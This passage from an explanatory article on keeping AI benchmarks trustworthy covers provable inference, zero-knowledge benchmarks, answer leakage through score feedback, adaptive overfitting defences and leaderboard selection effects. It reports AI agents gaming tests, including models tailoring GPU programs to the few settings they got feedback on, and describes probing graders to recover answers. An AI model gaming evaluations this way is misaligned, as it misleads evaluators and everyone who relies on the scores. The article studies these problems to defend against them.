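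Two systems from November 2026 handle larger models and are faster still. One is Solberg's Sable, which needs 40 to 64 times less time per parameter and token than zkLLM. The other is FlashProve, which Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents as a way for a company to commit to a model and prove that each response came from it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives FlashProve's slowdown, and the other figures come from Solberg:

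| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama 4 Maverick (400.7 billion parameters) |
| Hardware | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | One H100 GPU |
| Tokens proved per second | 44 | About 111, in batches of 24 requests |
| Slowdown | 41 to 50 times | 70 to 95 times |
| Size of one proof | 134.8 MiB | About 18.8 MB |
| Hides the weights | No | Yes |

Llama 4 Maverick uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for any one token, so it takes less computation to prove than its size suggests. By default, FlashProve checks a single token of the response, which is enough for a multiple-choice question. At the speed in the table, 1,000 questions of 1,024 tokens each would take about two and a half hours. Sable proves the whole response. It needs 92.5 seconds and 6.4 cents of computing for 4,096 tokens, so 1,000 questions of that length would take about 26 hours and cost $64.

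Sable and FlashProve are efficient enough for a real evaluation, but they have other limitations. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights. Solberg therefore recommends Sable for models whose weights are already public. FlashProve's commitment to the weights can be used for at most 688,127 batches, far more than a test needs, and *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a design without such a limit. Researchers have used a proof checker to prove that FlashProve's protocol is secure, but they have only tested the programs that implement it.

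Both systems also replace the original model with a version that calculates in whole numbers, since a proof needs exactly repeatable arithmetic. For Qwen2.5-32B, this version's top-ranked next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. For two newer Qwen models, the replacement changed scores on two standard benchmarks by at most 1.7 percentage points. Even this small change could reverse the ranking of two closely matched models.

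*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) saves computation by proving only a sample of the model's layers, and extends this to a model with 70 billion parameters. Most of its timings are single measurements, and the result for that model comes from one run.

None of this keeps the questions from a developer who runs the model. *NanoZK* (2026), which proves a model's computation layer by layer, can hide a prompt from whoever checks the proof, but the developer running the model still sees it in plaintext. With these proofs, an evaluator can verify that the responses came from the model the developer committed to. Outsiders still have to trust the evaluator to grade those responses correctly against the hidden answers.

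### Problems that need no answer key

*P⁴Bench* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, ICML 2026) avoids a hidden answer key by using public problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. A model's provider submits a zero-knowledge proof that the model's answer is correct, and anyone can verify the proof without learning the answer. Readers therefore don't have to trust an organizer to validate the problems, grade the answers and report the scores.

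The benchmark has two types of problem. The first, Boolean satisfiability (SAT), asks for true-or-false values that make a formula true. A very small example is

(A or B) and (not A or C) and (not B or not C)

One solution is to make A and C true and B false. Checking a solution is quick, even though finding one can be extremely hard when there are thousands of variables.

The second type is the discrete logarithm problem. A small example is to find a number x such that 3ˣ leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 17. The answer is 4, because 3⁴ = 81 and 81 = 4 × 17 + 13. With very large numbers, a computer can still check a proposed x quickly, but no one knows an efficient general method for finding x on an ordinary computer.

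For each type, Zhao and colleagues turn the check into a zkSNARK circuit. In the second example, the provider would prove that it knows an x that gives the remainder 13, without revealing that x is 4. The circuit only substitutes an answer into the problem, so it should need far less computation than one that runs a language model. In experiments with leading models, Zhao and colleagues found that the benchmark separated stronger models from weaker ones and that the proofs were practical to make and verify.

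In this design, the problem itself determines which answers are correct, so the organizer can't get one wrong or change it later. With hashed answers, a model can raise its score by testing guesses. This design avoids that weakness because testing candidates is a legitimate part of solving a SAT problem.

But the proof shows only that the provider has a correct solution, which could have come from a person or a specialized solver instead of the model. The proofs by South and colleagues do tie an output to a particular model, but they require much more computation. The proof in *P⁴Bench* also hides the answer only from others, since a provider whose model has solved a problem knows the answer and can train later models on it.

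The method works only for questions where a short calculation can confirm the answer. No calculation on the words of the question can confirm that tungsten has the highest melting point of any metal, so a test of such facts still needs an answer key and somebody to check it.

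## What scores and feedback give away

Encryption, enclaves and separate graders can stop people from reading the stored answers. But the evaluator eventually has to report a score, and because the score depends on those answers, anyone who sees it learns something about them.

### One changed answer

Bricman gives the example of a test that reports only the number of correct answers. Suppose a developer submits answers to 1,000 questions and gets 640 right. The developer then changes one answer from "tungsten" to "osmium" and submits again. If the total drops to 639, "tungsten" is right. If it rises to 641, "osmium" is right, and if it stays at 640, neither is. Better protection for the answer file would not prevent this, because the grader is working as intended.

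The amount a grader's reply can reveal depends on how many different replies are possible. It is usually measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. On a 1,000-question test, a total score carries at most about 10 bits. A list of which answers were right carries up to 1,000 bits, and if every question has a yes-or-no answer, that list reveals the whole answer key from a single submission.

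### How a reused test loses its value

A developer can also inflate a score without learning any particular answer. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, explains that a score on hidden data is a fair estimate only if the model is independent of that data. A team breaks this independence when it changes its model because of an earlier score. After many rounds, the model may overfit to the test, so that its score keeps rising while it gets no better at other questions of the same kind.

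In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated the effect on pure noise. They generated 20,000 data points with 10,000 random attributes each, labeled every point by a coin toss, and kept half as a hidden test set. A simulated analyst looked for attributes that seemed to predict the label, checked each one against the hidden half, and combined the best 500. The model scored over 63% on the hidden half, although no model's true accuracy on coin tosses can exceed 50%.

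Their remedy, an algorithm called Thresholdout, stands between the analyst and the hidden data:

1. The analyst submits a model, and the algorithm scores it on both the training data and the hidden data.
2. If the two scores are close, the analyst gets back only the training score, and so learns just that the two roughly agree.
3. If they are further apart, the analyst gets the hidden score with some random noise added, and the algorithm deducts one from a fixed budget.
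4. When the budget runs out, the algorithm stops answering.

In the coin-toss experiment, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting, though the settings were looser than the mathematical guarantee requires. Hardt writes that the number of times an analyst can safely use the hidden set grows roughly as the square of its size, so doubling the set would allow about four times as many uses.

An evaluator of a language model usually has no training data that matches the test. Dwork and colleagues note that the estimate in the first step can come from elsewhere, so in principle an evaluator could use a score on public practice questions instead.

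### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a simpler rule for leaderboards, which need to show only each team's best result. They state it in terms of errors. In terms of accuracy, if a is the new submission's score, b is the best score reported so far and η is a fixed margin, the leaderboard shows

a, rounded to the nearest multiple of η, if a > b + η

b, otherwise

Suppose the margin is 2 percentage points and the leaderboard shows 64%. A developer who changes one answer and raises the number correct from 640 to 641 still sees 64%, so Bricman's comparison reveals nothing. The display changes only when a submission gets at least 661 right, and then it shows 66%. Starting from 64%, the display can change at most 17 times, no matter how many submissions the developer makes.

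Blum and Hardt prove that, with a suitable margin, the difference between the reported score and the best true score so far is very likely to be at most on the order of

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of questions. When a leaderboard shows exact scores, the error can grow as √(k/n). Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions on a 1,000-question test multiplies that second expression by ten but raises the Ladder's by only 12%. No method can guarantee an error that grows more slowly than √(log k / n).

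These expressions leave out constants, which matter for small tests. With 1,000 questions and 100 submissions, the full formula guarantees only that the error is below about 33 points at 95% confidence, even with the best choice of margin. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) gets a stronger guarantee by reporting only whether a submission beat the previous best. With 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, its formula gives an error of at most 10.5 points for 1,000 questions and 4.7 points for 5,000.

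The Ladder did better in tests than its guarantee suggests. Blum and Hardt simulated a competitor who deliberately tried to inflate a score on 4,000 hidden labels. With exact scores, the leaderboard quickly became misleading, while a version of the Ladder that sets its margin automatically showed only a small bias. They also reran a real contest with 1,785 submissions from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, and the Ladder barely changed the top ten. Because that contest had little overfitting, the rerun shows that the Ladder does little harm to an accurate leaderboard but doesn't show whether it would fix a misleading one.

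Later work found limits to the Ladder. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness that leads to severe overfitting when the test set is small. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. A company could weaken the Ladder in the same way by entering many versions of a model under different names.

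### What happened on real leaderboards

During a contest, Kaggle shows competitors their scores on one part of the hidden data on a public leaderboard, then uses the other part for a private leaderboard that sets the final ranking. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) explains that the private leaderboard is meant to counter overfitting to the public one. In a Higgs boson detection contest with nearly 2,000 participants, the team that led the public leaderboard finished eighth on the private one. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team said it had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score.

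Such cases seem to be uncommon. Bertran and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 Kaggle competitions that found little evidence of substantial overfitting. They also cite researchers who built new test sets for two heavily used image benchmarks. Models scored lower on the new images, but improvements on the old tests mostly carried over to the new ones.

These studies looked at human competitors, but an AI agent can try many more versions. Bertran and colleagues therefore had agents based on Claude search for better machine-learning models on eight datasets. The scores that guided the search were within 1.9 points of scores on untouched data when the agents got one-bit feedback on the five classification datasets. The agents overfitted badly only when the researchers gave them the test examples and told them to maximize the score at all costs. Under those conditions, 38 of 102 results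 were more than 10% better on the exposed data than on untouched data.

Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, found much more overfitting in a different experiment. Three leading models, which had not been told to game the test, wrote programs for graphics processors. After each attempt, they received detailed results for a few test settings, such as particular input sizes. A final check used a setting that was not part of the search. Of 53 clear speedups, 16 (30%) did not carry over to it. Two of those programs had no room to improve in the new setting, but the other 14 had in some way been tailored to the settings the models got feedback on. One ran eight times as fast as the original in those settings but 10% slower than the original in the final check.

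The number of test items probably explains much of the difference. Bertran and colleagues scored each model on thousands of examples, while Gallego's programs typically faced about three settings and could detect which one they were running in. Gallego gives a formula for how far a score between 0 and 1 could overstate a model's true performance:

r = √( ((k + 1) × ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / 2N )

Here k is the total feedback in bits, N is the number of test items, and β is the accepted chance of being wrong. To keep r below 0.1 over ten rounds, with a 5% chance of being wrong, an evaluator would need about 530 settings with one-bit replies and about 67,000 with the detailed feedback the models received.

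### Picking the best of many scores

A score can also be too high even when nothing about the test has leaked. Suppose a developer has 27 variants of a model, all of which would get 64% in the long run, and tests each on a different set of 1,000 questions. Their scores would vary by luck, and the highest would be about 67% on average. A developer who published only that score would overstate the model's accuracy by about 3 points.

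In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard where people compare responses from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site let some companies test in private and publish only the result they preferred. The researchers counted 27 private variants that Meta tested before it released Llama 4.

To measure the effect, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. The margins of error were around 20 points or more, so chance could explain much of even the larger gap. A company exploits this chance variation when it picks its best score. The researchers also simulated the gain from testing more variants,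 but they report its size inconsistently, as about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

The same paper documents a real leak, though of questions and not of answers, since Chatbot Arena has no answer key. A company that serves its model through its own API can collect every prompt users send to that model. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all the data. They then trained three versions of a small model with different shares of Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the site:

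| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate against a fixed rival model more than doubled, while accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly. The experiment shows how much access to the prompts can raise the win rate, but it doesn't show that any company trained on them.

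Hiding questions and answers does not stop a company from selecting which scores to publish. Singh and colleagues would address this by publishing every score and limiting the number of private variants, for example to three at a time. With every score published, a company could still keep the prompts.

Selection can inflate the top score on a leaderboard even when every developer submits only once, because the model that ranks first is likely to have been lucky as well as good. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimates that the top score was more than 1 point too high on 7 of 14 benchmarks. On 12 of the 14, the leader was statistically indistinguishable from at least one other model.

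### What to report back

An evaluator can choose how much feedback to give. The table applies Gallego's formula to a test with 1,000 questions, at 95% confidence. It assumes ten submissions except where it gives another number:

| Feedback | Bits per submission | Possible overstatement | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None during development | 0 | 4 points | The developer can't spot a faulty setup or a misread format |
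| Whether the score improved | 1 | 7 points | The developer can't see the size of a gain |
| Total rounded to the nearest 5 points | 4.4 | 13 points | Close models look equal |
| Exact total, two submissions only | 10 | 9 points | There is little chance to correct a mistake |
| Exact total | 10 | 19 points | The developer can't see which questions the model fails |
| Result for each question | 1,000 | No useful limit | None |

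These figures are worst cases, which assume that the developer uses every bit as effectively as possible and that the questions are a random sample of the subject. Evidence from Kaggle and from Bertran and colleagues suggests that ordinary use does much less damage. The figures are more useful for comparing policies than for predicting errors.

Per-question results are the most useful to a developer fixing a model's weaknesses, but they also leak by far the most about the held-out answers. An evaluator can safely provide them for a separate set of public practice questions, though this requires writing more questions.

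Rounding helps only if it is coarse. When Blum and Hardt wrote their paper, Kaggle rounded scores to five decimal places, which hides nothing on a test with 1,000 questions. They show that a determined competitor can still inflate a score if the rounding steps are no larger than 1/√n, where n is the number of questions. For 1,000 questions, that is about 3 percentage points.

A limit on submissions is easy to explain and lets the evaluator report exact totals, but it works only if the evaluator can tell who is submitting, because a developer could otherwise use several accounts to get around the limit.

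One-bit feedback may be less of a handicap than it seems. In experiments by Bertran and colleagues, agents that learned only whether they had improved did at least as well on all eight datasets as agents that saw exact scores. The agents had plenty of training data, so the result may not apply to a developer who relies on the test to find out what a model can't do.

The agent taking a test doesn't need the same feedback as its developer. The evaluator can withhold scores from the agent, as SplitBench does, and still give the developer a total afterwards. This loses little on most tasks, because the evaluator wants to measure a single attempt. It doesn't work for tasks like Gallego's, where the agent is supposed to improve its program in response to measurements.

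### Questions and network traffic

Limiting feedback doesn't protect the questions, because in an ordinary API test the developer can log all of them on the first run, before the evaluator reports any score.

An outsider who can only watch the network may also learn something about a conversation, even if encryption hides the text. Language models usually send their responses in small pieces whose size and timing vary with the content. *Whisper Leak* (2025) inferred from encrypted traffic whether a conversation was about a chosen topic. For most of the models tested, its classifiers scored above 98% on a measure where 100% is perfect. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) used only response traffic to sort prompts into six categories with 67.4% accuracy, compared with 16.7% for guessing.

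Both studies identified the subject or type of a prompt, not its wording, so their methods would not recover an answer key. They could still matter for a confidential test, because an observer might learn that somebody is questioning a model about a sensitive subject. Unlike the hardware side channels that affect enclaves, this leak requires no control of the machine that runs the model.

### When to replace the questions

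Thresholdout stops answering once its budget runs out, and an evaluator could likewise retire a set of questions. By Gallego's formula, a test with 1,000 questions can give 23 one-bit replies, or two exact total scores, before its scores could be overstated by more than 10 points. With 10,000 questions, the limits are 283 replies or 21 totals. Following these limits strictly would probably mean discarding many questions that were still usable, since reused tests have in practice overstated scores much less than the worst case allows.

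Developers' access to the questions is a stronger reason to replace them, because it doesn't depend on how often the evaluator reports a score. Truong and colleagues cite a comparison in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, and none of ten recent ones. Those problems were public, but a private question could become just as uninformative once a developer has logged it and trained on it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises treating benchmarks as temporary and refreshing them regularly.

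Some tests generate questions from templates so that each model gets new ones. NIST's face recognition tests reuse the same data instead. Truong and colleagues report that NIST often keeps its test data secret even after an evaluation ends, which is possible because companies hand their software over to NIST. Reusing the data avoids the difficulty First Proof had in comparing rounds with different questions.

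When an evaluator writes new questions, they have to differ enough from the old ones. Chatbot Arena gets fresh prompts from its users every day, but Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025. Their training experiment suggests that exact repeats are only part of the problem, because a developer can train a model on saved questions from last year to raise its score on new ones from the same source.
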